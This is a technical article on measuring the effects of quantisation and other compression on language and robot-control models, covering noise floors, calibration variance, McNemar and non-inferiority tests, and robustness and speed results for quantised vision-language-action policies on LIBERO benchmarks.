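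Joshi and colleagues' strongest argument is that deterministic evaluation can miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests of a certain kind when it samples at random, a greedy run may never produce one, however often the evaluator repeats it, but 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. They also report that models which seem reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often fail when it is rephrased, and that methods which combine several sampled solutions lose accuracy when deterministic decoding makes every solution the same.

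These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer per question, but weaker reasons to avoid batch-invariant kernels. Such kernels fix the probabilities, but an evaluator can still sample hundreds of answers to each question. Differences between the answers then come from the model's own probabilities and not from how busy the server was. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update has not changed a system's behaviour, and for some scientific audits.

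Batch-invariant kernels are still slower, and they can still give false confidence. Repeating a greedy test with them on one machine would give a standard deviation of zero, even for the model whose AIME'24 accuracy varied by 9.15 points across 12 settings.

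## Telling a compression effect from noise

With batch-invariant kernels, repeated runs on the same questions give the same score, so their standard deviation is zero. This is not an error bar, because repeating the same calculation can't show how the score would change with other questions, another calibration sample or another engine.

The difference between a baseline and its compressed version has three kinds of uncertainty, and an evaluator has to measure each one differently.

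| Uncertainty | What to repeat | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The run | The evaluation, after restarting the engine or changing the batch size or hardware | Weights and test items |
| The compression procedure | The compression itself, with a new calibration sample or training seed | Test items |
| The finite test set | Nothing, because the spread between items supplies the estimate | Both models |

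An error bar reflects only the sources of variation included in the experiment. Anand (2026), in *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*, ran ten random searches for the best way to divide 2-, 4- and 8-bit precision among the parts of a small model. The best search method beat uniform 4-bit rounding at predicting text in all ten. These repeats measure only the effect of randomness in the search, because the model and texts stayed the same. The advantage also didn't carry over to 400 science questions, where one model found this way answered 156 correctly and the uniform version answered 163.

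### Restarts compared with quantisation

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a study from November 2026, measured run-to-run differences and quantisation effects on the same 2,400 questions, the first 200 from each of 12 public tasks. It used two models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion weights and Clef with 27 billion. Both choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. All runs used a single Nvidia machine.

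Many comparisons run the baseline in one engine and the quantised model in another, which mixes the effect of quantisation with the effect of the engine. This study compared each quantised build with a BF16 build in the same engine. It then kept the weights fixed and changed the engine, the batch size or a kernel, or restarted the server. The table shows how many of the 2,400 decisions changed. The counts include changes from one wrong option to another, so they are somewhat higher than counts of answer flips.

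| What changed | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| One kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
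| Quantisation to 8 bits, vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Every 4-bit build changed at least 3.8 times as many decisions as the largest other source of changes for the same model. The 8-bit results depend on the noise floor used. Q8_0 changed 21 and 25 decisions, hardly more than the 20 and 22 from restarting the NVFP4 build. But Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the BF16 build changed nothing, so its effect is clear against that floor. Before analysing the results, the researchers had predicted that FP8 would be no noisier than a BF16 restart and that switching engines would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation, but both predictions were wrong.

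A count of zero is also subject to noise. If none of 2,400 decisions change, the true rate of change could still be as high as 0.15%.

The researchers started the larger model's FP8 and NVFP4 builds a third time. The three FP8 servers produced identical decisions. For NVFP4, the first server differed from each of the others on 22 decisions, but the second and third differed on only 4. Comparing only those two would have given a noise floor less than a fifth as high. The first server had compiled its program from scratch and processed the full test files, while the later ones loaded a stored program and processed only the 2,400 questions. The researchers can't tell whether either difference was the cause. They recommend restarting several times and reporting the largest difference between any two runs.

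Restarting the server changed which decisions differed from the baseline more than how many. The three NVFP4 servers differed from the BF16 model in transformers on 137, 139 and 137 decisions, so an evaluator shouldn't subtract the 22 from the 137. The effects of compression and of switching engines can also cancel. The smaller model's FP8 build differed from BF16 on 51 decisions when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the baseline ran in a different engine.

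These floors come from two related models on one machine. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an uncompressed Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, many of which need written answers. An identical rerun flipped 1.3% of the answers, and changing the engine or the GPUs flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Small image models have a floor too. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (Yadav, 2026), the same 8-bit classifier got 262 of 300 images right with one set of software routines and 265 with another.

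The scoring program has to stay the same too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised a model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's output.

### Compressing the same model again

Every restart of the engine loads the same compressed weights, so restarting can't reveal an unlucky calibration sample. To measure how much results vary with the calibration sample, the evaluator has to compress the model again with new samples.

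Singh quantised four Llama and Qwen models to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ. Each method ran five times, using a new sample of 128 web passages each time, and both methods used the same samples. In five of the eight comparisons on MMLU and GSM8K, the better method changed with the sample. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the average gap between the methods was 1.7 points, but GPTQ's accuracy varied by 4.0 points across samples and AWQ's by 2.5. Averages over all five samples were more reliable. When Singh resampled the results, the ranking of the averages held more than 95% of the time in six of the eight comparisons.

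Other experiments found much less variation. *REAL-Q* (2026) reports perplexities between 21.57 and 21.68 for a small Qwen model quantised to 4 bits with five different calibration samples. *OPTIMA* (2025) pruned half the weights of a 1-billion-weight Llama with five different samples, and average accuracy over six tasks had a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. It claims a gain of 1.39 points over Wanda, which the choice of sample can't plausibly explain. The same variation would cast doubt on a claimed gain of 0.2 points.

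Using the same seeds for both sides of a comparison removes some of this noise. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) gives results for Mistral-7B at 2 bits with two sources of calibration data and four seeds.

| Seed | Source 1 | Source 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 44.67% | 45.15% | +0.48 |
| 123 | 44.74% | 44.90% | +0.16 |
| 456 | 42.53% | 42.69% | +0.16 |
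| 789 | 44.99% | 45.03% | +0.04 |

Seed 456 gave a poor model with either source. Comparing the first source at seed 456 with the second at seed 42 would show a gap of 2.6 points, nearly all of it due to the seed.

When the procedure includes training, the training seed also matters. Yadav trained the same small image network five times and quantised each copy to 8 bits with the same calibration images. On 300 test images, quantisation changed the number of correct answers by −9, +1, −7, 0 and −5. Testing only one copy could have shown anything from a loss of 3 percentage points to a slight gain. Changing the size and make-up of the calibration set changed the result by less than one image.

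Retraining a language model can vary even more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a set of Greek reasoning questions. They didn't compress the model, but retraining after pruning carries the same risk. To find a difference Δ between two recipes when runs have a standard deviation of σ, they estimate that each recipe needs about

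n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

runs, for a 90% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. With their σ of 4.4 points, a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs per recipe. That figure is rough, since it rests on three runs, one of which went badly.

More test questions can't make up for too few compressed copies. If σ is the standard deviation between copies, K is the number of copies and s is the standard error from the test set, then the overall standard error is roughly

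√( σ² / K + s² )

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and s is 0.75. With a single copy, the overall standard error is 1.7 points. Testing that copy on ten times as many questions reduces it only to 1.5, while testing five copies on the original questions reduces it to 1.0.

### McNemar's test and the paired standard error

The third uncertainty comes from the limited number of test items. In the invented example of 1,000 questions, compression lost L = 32 right answers and gained G = 24, so accuracy fell by 0.8 points. If compression had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 56 flipped answers would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

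(L − G)² / (L + G) = 8² / 56 = 1.14

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this loss could easily be chance. The formula excludes the 944 questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version that tests only for losses. It calculates the probability of at least 32 heads in 56 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.17.

The paired standard error shows how precisely the test measured the loss:

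paired: √( L + G − (L − G)² / N ) / N = 0.75 points

unpaired: √( p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N ) = 2.2 points

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 0.630 and 0.622. The unpaired formula allows for the possibility that one model happened to get easier questions. Both models answered the same ones, so that allowance is unnecessary and makes the error bar almost three times too wide. With the paired formula, the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.3.

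If the same proportions held for 10,000 questions, there would be 320 losses and 240 gains. McNemar's statistic would be 11.4 and the paired standard error 0.24 points, which gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.3 points of loss. The net loss would still be 0.8 points, but chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The unpaired standard error would be 0.68 points, still too large to detect a loss of that size.

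The noise-floor study also ran its models on a full set of 31,275 questions, where the number of flipped answers was a poor guide to whether accuracy had fallen. The smaller model's FP8 build lost 193 right answers and gained 129. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, but the statistic was 12.7, which indicates a clear loss. The larger model's Q4_K_M build flipped more than twice as many answers, but it lost 436 and gained 430, for a statistic of 0.04 and no sign of a loss in accuracy.

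Flip counts need a measured noise floor more than accuracy differences do, because numerical noise alone causes some flips. Noise that affects answers independently produces about as many gains as losses, and the paired standard error of the accuracy difference already includes it. In the experiments by Kübler and colleagues, none of the uncompressed reruns showed a significant loss. Two 8-bit versions of the model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but the first had almost exactly the baseline's accuracy, while the second lost 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

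A statistically significant drop in score doesn't prove that compression caused it. A 4-bit Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for its baseline, a gap too large to attribute to chance. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same model in another inference engine, the loss was much smaller, and they suspect a bug in vLLM.

Only flipped answers help tell a compression effect from noise, so one study suggests using shorter tests. It ran the baseline ten times with random sampling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and dropped the questions that the baseline always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the test but kept 86% of the flips from one compressed version and 89% from another. The accuracy loss is larger on the shorter test than on the full one, so evaluators can't report it as the loss users should expect.

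### Seventy-five copies of one photograph

A corruption test with 1,000 photographs, 15 corruptions and 5 severities has 75,000 test images but far fewer independent observations. If a photograph shows one of two nearly identical kinds of crab, compression may flip the answer on most of its 75 copies. Counting these flips as independent makes the error bar much too narrow. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a simulated network run that produces a million packet delays but is still only one run.

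If each photograph has m copies, and the results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 75 copies of each image and a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 15.8 times the naive estimate. The true standard error is then about four times the naive one, and the 75,000 images provide as much information as roughly 4,700 independent ones.

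The evaluator can get a valid 95% interval by resampling the original photographs. They draw 1,000 photographs at random with replacement, including all 75 copies and both models' answers each time a photograph is drawn, and calculate the accuracy difference. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the ends of the interval. The same procedure works for mean corruption error and the other robustness scores.

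For a single corruption at a single severity, each photograph appears once, so McNemar's test is valid without adjustment. Frames from one video, translations of one question and multiple sampled answers to one problem need the same treatment as corrupted copies of one photograph. Resampling photographs doesn't measure how results would vary with new corruptions, because the test's 15 corruptions stay fixed.

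Training runs can also share data. In Yadav's experiments, each model trained on nine-tenths of the photographs and was tested on the rest, so any two training sets shared eight-ninths of their photographs. Yadav corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by 1.45.

### Testing many corruptions

If compression has no effect, an evaluator who tests 15 corruptions separately at the 5% level has up to a 54% chance of at least one false alarm, which is the figure for independent tests. Testing 75 combinations of corruption and severity at the same level would produce almost four false alarms on average.

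Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. The evaluator sorts the 15 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The evaluator compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/15 and accepts every effect up to the last one that passes. In this invented example, the other 12 p-values are all above 0.05.

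| Corruption | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Shot noise | 0.0020 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |

The first two effects pass the Holm correction, and all three pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Yadav used Holm for the two main tests registered before the experiments, and Benjamini–Hochberg to screen 16 later comparisons for differences worth testing directly.

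Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a headline result lose its significance. Kübler and colleagues say their method can confidently attribute losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation. Their example is a 70-billion-parameter Llama whose stored intermediate results they cut to 8 bits. Its p-value was 0.025 with all tasks pooled. But the same table covers 13 compressed versions, and the result is no longer significant after Holm's correction across them. It would be significant for someone who had planned to test only that version.

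They also offer ways to combine several tasks into one decision. Pooling all the flips works best when the damage is widespread, while testing the largest standardised drop works best when only one task suffers. The largest-drop test uses simulation to account for having picked the worst task. Both methods assume that the tasks contain different items, so they don't apply directly to 15 corruptions of the same photographs. An evaluator can adapt the largest-drop test by tossing a coin for each photograph and swapping the two models' results on all its copies if the coin lands heads. Repeating this many times shows how large the worst drop would be if the two models were interchangeable.

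### Showing that a loss is small

A test that finds no significant loss may simply have been too small to find one. With 20 questions, almost any compressed model would pass. To support the claim that a loss doesn't matter, the evaluator needs a non-inferiority test, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as a tolerance set in advance. The model passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss lies below the tolerance. (Using the 90% interval leaves a 5% risk of error on that side.)

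| Questions | Loss | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Loss below 2 points? | Loss below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | −0.43 to 2.03 | no | not shown | not shown |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.41 to 1.19 | yes | shown | not shown |

In the invented example, 1,000 questions are too few to show either that accuracy fell or that the loss is below 2 points. With 10,000 questions, the results show that accuracy fell by less than 2 points, which may be a small enough loss to accept.

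The tolerated loss should depend on how much harm errors would do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set its tolerance at 2 points before collecting data, but chose that figure because 2,000 items were too few to resolve a smaller difference. It advises users to set a stricter tolerance if mistakes would do serious harm. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed a loss of 3 points on 542 programming tasks. After Holm's correction, its 4-bit format passed the test easily for a model with 3 billion weights, but narrowly failed for those with 1.5 and 7 billion, with a p-value of 0.051 for each. These failures don't show that the loss exceeds 3 points.

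Singh gives a formula for the number of items to plan for, which depends on the tolerance m and the expected flip rate:

N = flip rate × ( (1.645 + 0.842) / m )²

For a flip rate of 5.6% and a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives 866 items, enough for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test if the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 0.8 points, only 1.2 points of the tolerance remain, and the required number rises to about 2,400. Singh applies the same formula to equivalence tests, which must also rule out a gain larger than the tolerance. With the same number of items, they pass only about 60% of the time, so Singh's published item counts are too low to give the intended 80%.

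Most published comparisons are too small to show either that compression affects performance or that its effect is negligible. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of a quantised model with its baseline on one task. Of these, 390 showed a significant difference, 121 showed that any difference was below 2 points, and 11 of those showed both. The other 1,207 showed neither. A separate audit examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none used a tolerance set in advance.

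A claim about shifted data may require several such tests. For example, a claim that the loss is below 2 points on each of 15 corruptions requires the model to pass all 15 tests. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failure leaves the claim unsupported. But if a model with no loss has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it will pass all 15 only 3.5% of the time. The evaluator then needs to either use far more photographs than for a single test or make a claim about the average loss across corruptions instead.

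## Quantised robot policies tested for robustness and speed

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and returns movements for a robot arm. Each movement changes what the camera sees next, so a small rounding error can grow over hundreds of steps. The error may also be harmless, because many paths end with the bowl on the stove. Finding out requires closed-loop testing, in which the model acts until it succeeds or runs out of time.

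*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested quantised models over more than 180,000 attempts, or episodes. It ran each quantised model and its baseline on the same shifted tasks and kept the engine fixed within each comparison.

### Four policies and their standard test

LoopQ covers four policies, the roboticists' term for models that control robots. π0.5 has 3.4 billion weights. Its language model processes the images and instruction once, and then a smaller network, the action expert, refines random numbers into a sequence of ten movements in ten steps. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 generates movements in a similar way. UniVLA produces its actions one token at a time, as a chatbot produces text, while OpenVLA-OFT predicts a whole sequence of movements in one pass.

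The standard test is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated household tasks built for research on robots that keep learning. Papers on quantised policies usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot must pick the correct one of two identical bowls based on its location. Each Object task involves a different item. The Goal tasks have the same objects in the same places and differ only in what the robot must do. The Long tasks have several steps.

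LIBERO is a clean test because developers train policies on the human demonstrations it provides for every task. The uncompressed policies in LoopQ succeeded in 93–98% of episodes.

### Seven ways to disturb a task

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the 40 tasks in seven ways to make 10,030 shifted ones. The last column shows OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on altered tasks in the paper's first experiments. Its success rate on the unaltered tasks was 97.1%.

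| Perturbation | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | distance (up to doubled), position, angle | 59.7% |
| Robot's starting state | joint angles of the arm | 37.2% |
| Language | a language model rewrites the instruction | 81.5% |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% |
| Background | textures of walls, floor and table | 92.4% |
| Sensor noise | four kinds of blur, and fog | 76.7% |
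| Object layout | extra objects, or the target moved | 77.1% |

Newer policies lose ground too. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-plus for a policy called ABot-M0.

Two of the category names can mislead. The "sensor noise" category contains no random pixel noise, which is the corruption that did the most harm to pruned image networks. A good score on rewritten instructions may mean that the policy ignores them. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the instruction. When they asked for a different object, the arm usually fetched the original one.

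The benchmark also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels. A task is at level 1 if all four reference policies solved it and at level 5 if none did. Unlike the severities of ImageNet-C, these levels measure how hard a task is for existing policies rather than how strongly it was altered.

### Changing only the quantiser

Bukhari and colleagues compared three general-purpose methods, round-to-nearest (RTN), AWQ and GPTQ, with two designed for robots. *ActQuant* (2026) sets the number of bits for each part of a policy according to how much that part affects the policy's actions. *QuantVLA* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and rescales some of the results to undo drift from rounding.

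In each comparison, all methods started from the same checkpoint and quantised the same layers, which the robot-specific method had chosen. AWQ and GPTQ were calibrated on ordinary robot data, without perturbed inputs. Each version ran 1,000 or 2,000 LIBERO episodes and, for robustness, 2,016 or 5,014 LIBERO-plus tasks. Bukhari and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each version with its baseline on LIBERO-plus.

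π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT ran with real low-bit weights. GR00T and UniVLA used simulated quantisation, so their results concern success only. (OpenVLA-OFT also had a simulated run.)

### Losses that LIBERO missed

The table shows changes in success from the baseline, in percentage points. The brackets give the baseline's success on LIBERO and LIBERO-plus.

| Policy and baseline | Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
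|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (96.5%, 86.6%) | RTN, 4-bit | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 (96.5%, 86.6%) | AWQ, 4-bit | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| π0.5 (96.5%, 86.6%) | GPTQ, 4-bit | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant's engine (97.0%, 82.9%) | ActQuant, 4-bit | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant's engine (97.0%, 82.9%) | ActQuant, 3-bit | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant's engine (97.0%, 82.9%) | RTN, 3-bit | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| GR00T (93.0%, 78.2%) | RTN, 4-bit | +0.1 | 0.0 |
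| GR00T (93.0%, 78.2%) | QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA (92.7%, 52.5%) | RTN, 4-bit | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA (92.7%, 52.5%) | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| UniVLA (92.7%, 52.5%) | GPTQ, 4-bit | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (96.6%, 73.0%) | RTN, 4-bit | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (96.6%, 73.0%) | ActQuant, 4-bit | −1.3 | −4.9 |

Five of these versions had no significant loss on LIBERO but lost between 1.5 and 4.3 points on LIBERO-plus. QuantVLA is the clearest case because both of its tests had about 2,000 episodes. The evidence for UniVLA is weaker because each version was tested on only 1,000 episodes of LIBERO, where a difference of about 2.3 points could be chance, and on five times as many of LIBERO-plus. Some of UniVLA's losses may have been present on LIBERO too, but too small to detect.

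UniVLA was the only policy whose score fell significantly with general-purpose 4-bit methods. AWQ also lost 1.0 point in the simulated OpenVLA-OFT run, but this was not significant after Holm's correction. On π0.5 and GR00T, 3 of the 56 results for individual perturbations were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Neither of the calibrated methods, AWQ and GPTQ, was significantly more robust than RTN on any policy.

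QuantVLA lost the most under changed camera viewpoints (10.8 points) and rewritten instructions (6.6 points). By suite, it lost 12.3 points on Goal and almost nothing on Spatial or Long. Goal tasks differ only in their instructions, so quantisation may have damaged the policy's use of language, though that would not explain the loss under changed viewpoints.

These results do not show that methods designed for robots are inherently worse. ActQuant and QuantVLA ran with 8-bit activations, while the general-purpose 4-bit versions of π0.5 and GR00T in the table kept theirs at 16 bits. QuantVLA's released code also fixes its activation ranges after the first request, so a later, unusual input may exceed them. Bukhari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of activation precision from the rest of each method. RTN and ActQuant lost about the same at 3 bits, where both used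 8-bit activations.

### Harder tasks and larger losses

Splitting the results by difficulty shows where the losses occur. The figures are again changes in percentage points.

| Level | GR00T, QuantVLA | π0.5, ActQuant 3-bit | UniVLA, AWQ 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +1.8 | −0.3 | −7.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −5.7 |
| 3 | −4.0 | −8.4 | −1.2 |
| 4 | −5.0 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| 5 (hardest) | −12.4 | −6.7 | −4.6 |

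For GR00T and π0.5, quantisation did almost no harm on the easiest tasks and much more on hard ones. This agrees with the prediction that shifted inputs narrow the baseline's margins, so small errors change more decisions. Bukhari and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but they did not measure margins. UniVLA does not fit the pattern, as its largest loss was at level 1. Its success rate also had little room to fall in some categories. For example, the uncompressed policy succeeded on only 5.0% of tasks with a changed camera viewpoint.

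### Why comparing movements is not enough

Offline action error, which compares the quantised and baseline policies' movements on recorded images, is faster to measure than success in a robot simulator but may not predict it. LoopQ measures this error as the size of the difference between the two sequences of movements, relative to the size of the baseline's. For π0.5, it ranged from 0.2% for 8-bit RTN to 3.6% for 4-bit AWQ, yet success was the same. ActQuant at 4 bits had an error of 3.3%, slightly below AWQ's, but lost 2.3 points on LIBERO-plus.

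The average error also did not predict a crash. On one image, AWQ pushed an activation above the largest number that FP16 can store, and the server stopped. Bukhari and colleagues counted the 68 remaining episodes as failures, which lowered that version's score on the Goal suite to 84.4%.

A very large error may still be informative. QuantVLA's error on GR00T was 15%, compared with 0.5–1.7% for the general-purpose 4-bit methods, and the QuantVLA version was the only one to lose robustness. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar link when they rounded both weights and activations in π0.5's action expert to 4 bits. With 126 layers quantised, the policy succeeded in 7.0% of episodes. Quantising 41 more layers raised the success rate to 70.5% and reduced the error on recorded images by about a quarter. It is unclear why the extra rounding helped, but the effect disappeared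 when they calibrated on two robot episodes.

### A single layer, and a real arm

The good results for 4-bit RTN depend on which layers stay at 16 bits. LoopQ did not quantise OpenVLA-OFT's action head, which turns the network's internal numbers into movements. Xu and colleagues quantised it too, in simulation. Success on the Goal suite fell from 96% to 82% with 4-bit weights throughout, and to 2% when activations were also reduced to 8 bits.

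Much of the problem came from the last layer, which has only 28,672 weights. Quantising that layer alone, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, cut success on the Spatial suite from 100% to 18%. Leaving it at full precision and quantising the other 441 layers kept the policy within 2.5 points of its baseline on all four suites. The equivalent layer in π0.5 was not sensitive to quantisation, so not every policy needs its last layer kept at full precision.

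Xu and colleagues also tested policies on a physical robot arm. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5–100% of simulated LIBERO episodes, but in only 22% and 32% of attempts at two picking tasks on the real arm. The gap may not be due only to the move from simulation to a real robot, because they trained the physical policies separately and each physical result comes from just 50 attempts. The low success rates on the real arm are still a reason for caution about LoopQ, which has no physical tests.

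### One file in two engines

Bukhari and colleagues ran the same unquantised 16-bit π0.5 file in their own engine and in ActQuant's. Success rates on LIBERO were almost the same, at 96.5% in their engine and 97.0% in ActQuant's. On LIBERO-plus, they were 86.6% and 82.9%, a 3.7-point difference without any quantisation. The official PyTorch version scored 86.7% on LIBERO-plus.

Part of the difference may come from the random numbers that the action expert starts with. Bukhari and colleagues' engine draws new ones for every call, while ActQuant's reuses the same ones, which may make an uncertain policy repeat a failed movement instead of trying another. When Bukhari and colleagues fixed the random numbers in their own engine, success fell by 1.8 points, about half the gap. The rest of the gap was largest for rewritten instructions and sensor noise, possibly because the engines prepare text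 and images differently. Neither half was significant after Holm's correction, so the cause remains uncertain.

An evaluator who compared 4-bit ActQuant in its own engine with the 16-bit model in the other engine would find a loss of 5.9 points instead of 2.3, and wrongly attribute the whole loss to quantisation.

Other parts of the set-up also affect results. Xu and colleagues found that a different version of the physics simulator changed how objects settled at the start of a task. A policy also succeeded less often when it carried out 50 movements between observations instead of the intended 10.

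### What 200 episodes can show

Zhang and colleagues reported that QuantVLA raised GR00T's success on LIBERO from 86.5% to 88.0%. They ran 50 episodes per suite, or 200 in all, so the gain amounts to three episodes. For two independent samples of n episodes with a success rate near p, the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

This is 9.4 points with p = 0.87 and n = 200, 19 points for a single suite of 50 episodes, and 1.6 points with p = 0.965 and 2,000 episodes. In LoopQ's 2,000 episodes, QuantVLA scored 0.2 points below its baseline. The two experiments differ in their baselines as well as their size, since LoopQ's baseline scored 93.0% and the other scored 86.5%.

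A weak baseline can also make a method look better than it is. The paper introducing QVLA, another quantisation method for robots, reported that QVLA scored 96.7% on OpenVLA-OFT and AWQ scored 92.5%. When Bukhari and colleagues applied AWQ to the same layers, it scored 96.6%.

LoopQ's error bars may be somewhat too narrow, because McNemar's test treats the LIBERO-plus tasks as independent when they are all variants of the same 40 tasks. The same problem arises when a test set contains many corrupted copies of one photograph.

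### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

Quantisation reliably saved memory. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, 4-bit weights cut π0.5's peak memory use from 7.0 GiB to between 3.0 and 3.5 GiB. But every quantised version ran more slowly on the H100 than the 16-bit model in the same engine.

To run a layer, a GPU has to fetch the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. A layer is memory-bound if fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, and smaller weights can then speed it up. If the arithmetic takes longer, the layer is compute-bound, and smaller weights don't speed it up and can even slow it down, because the GPU first has to convert them back.

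Whether a layer is memory-bound or compute-bound depends largely on how many tokens it processes together. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a layer processing n tokens does about n operations per byte of weights. The H100 can do 835 trillion operations and fetch 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so computing and fetching take equal time at 214 operations per byte. π0.5's action expert processes 10 tokens at a time and does about 10 operations per byte, so it is strongly memory-bound. π0.5's language model processes 968 tokens at a time and does about 498 operations per byte when the other data it moves is included, so it is compute-bound.

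Every method that Bukhari and colleagues ran on π0.5 quantised the image encoder and language model and left the action expert at 16 bits. One call to the official policy takes 130.5 ms, of which the GPU works for 59.4 ms and the rest is overhead. The action expert accounts for 37.5 ms of the GPU time and the quantised layers for only 11.0 ms. Even if those layers took no time at all, the speed-up would be

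130.5 / (130.5 − 11.0) = 1.09

This ceiling applies to the uncompiled PyTorch version, where overhead takes up more than half of each call. In the engine that ran most of the quantised π0.5 models, a call took 66.8 ms, of which the same layers took about 14 ms, so the ceiling there is roughly 1.25, and the quantised versions fell far short of it.

Quantising the action expert's weights would not be enough either, because its weight multiplications take only 10.5 of its 37.5 ms. *CHASE-VLA* (Hyun, Min and colleagues, 2026) reduces both weights and activations in the action expert to 4 bits, and adjusts the activation ranges according to the refinement step and the robot's previous movements.

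### Measured speed on three GPUs

The table gives milliseconds per call. The L4 is a smaller data-centre GPU and the Thor is a computer built for robots. The software can convert 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, or it can round the activations to 8 bits and multiply integers.

| Version | H100 | L4 | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 16-bit | 67 | 167 | 186 |
| π0.5, 4-bit RTN, converted to 16 bits | 83 | 189 | 213 |
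| π0.5, 4-bit RTN, integer arithmetic | 89 | 154 | 247 |
| π0.5, 16-bit, compiled PyTorch | 32 | 158 | 126 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 16-bit | 77 | 286 | 255 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit RTN, converted to 16 bits | 103 | 352 | 341 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit RTN, integer arithmetic | not measured | 247 | 446 |

Only integer arithmetic on the L4 was faster than the 16-bit model, by 4–7% for π0.5 and 9–14% for OpenVLA-OFT across the 4-bit methods. The L4 fetches data slowly, so its balance point is higher, at 403 operations per byte, and π0.5's language model falls below it, which makes it memory-bound. But OpenVLA-OFT is compute-bound even on the L4 and gained more, so efficient integer kernels probably matter as well. The Thor fetches data even more slowly, yet integer arithmetic was slowest there.

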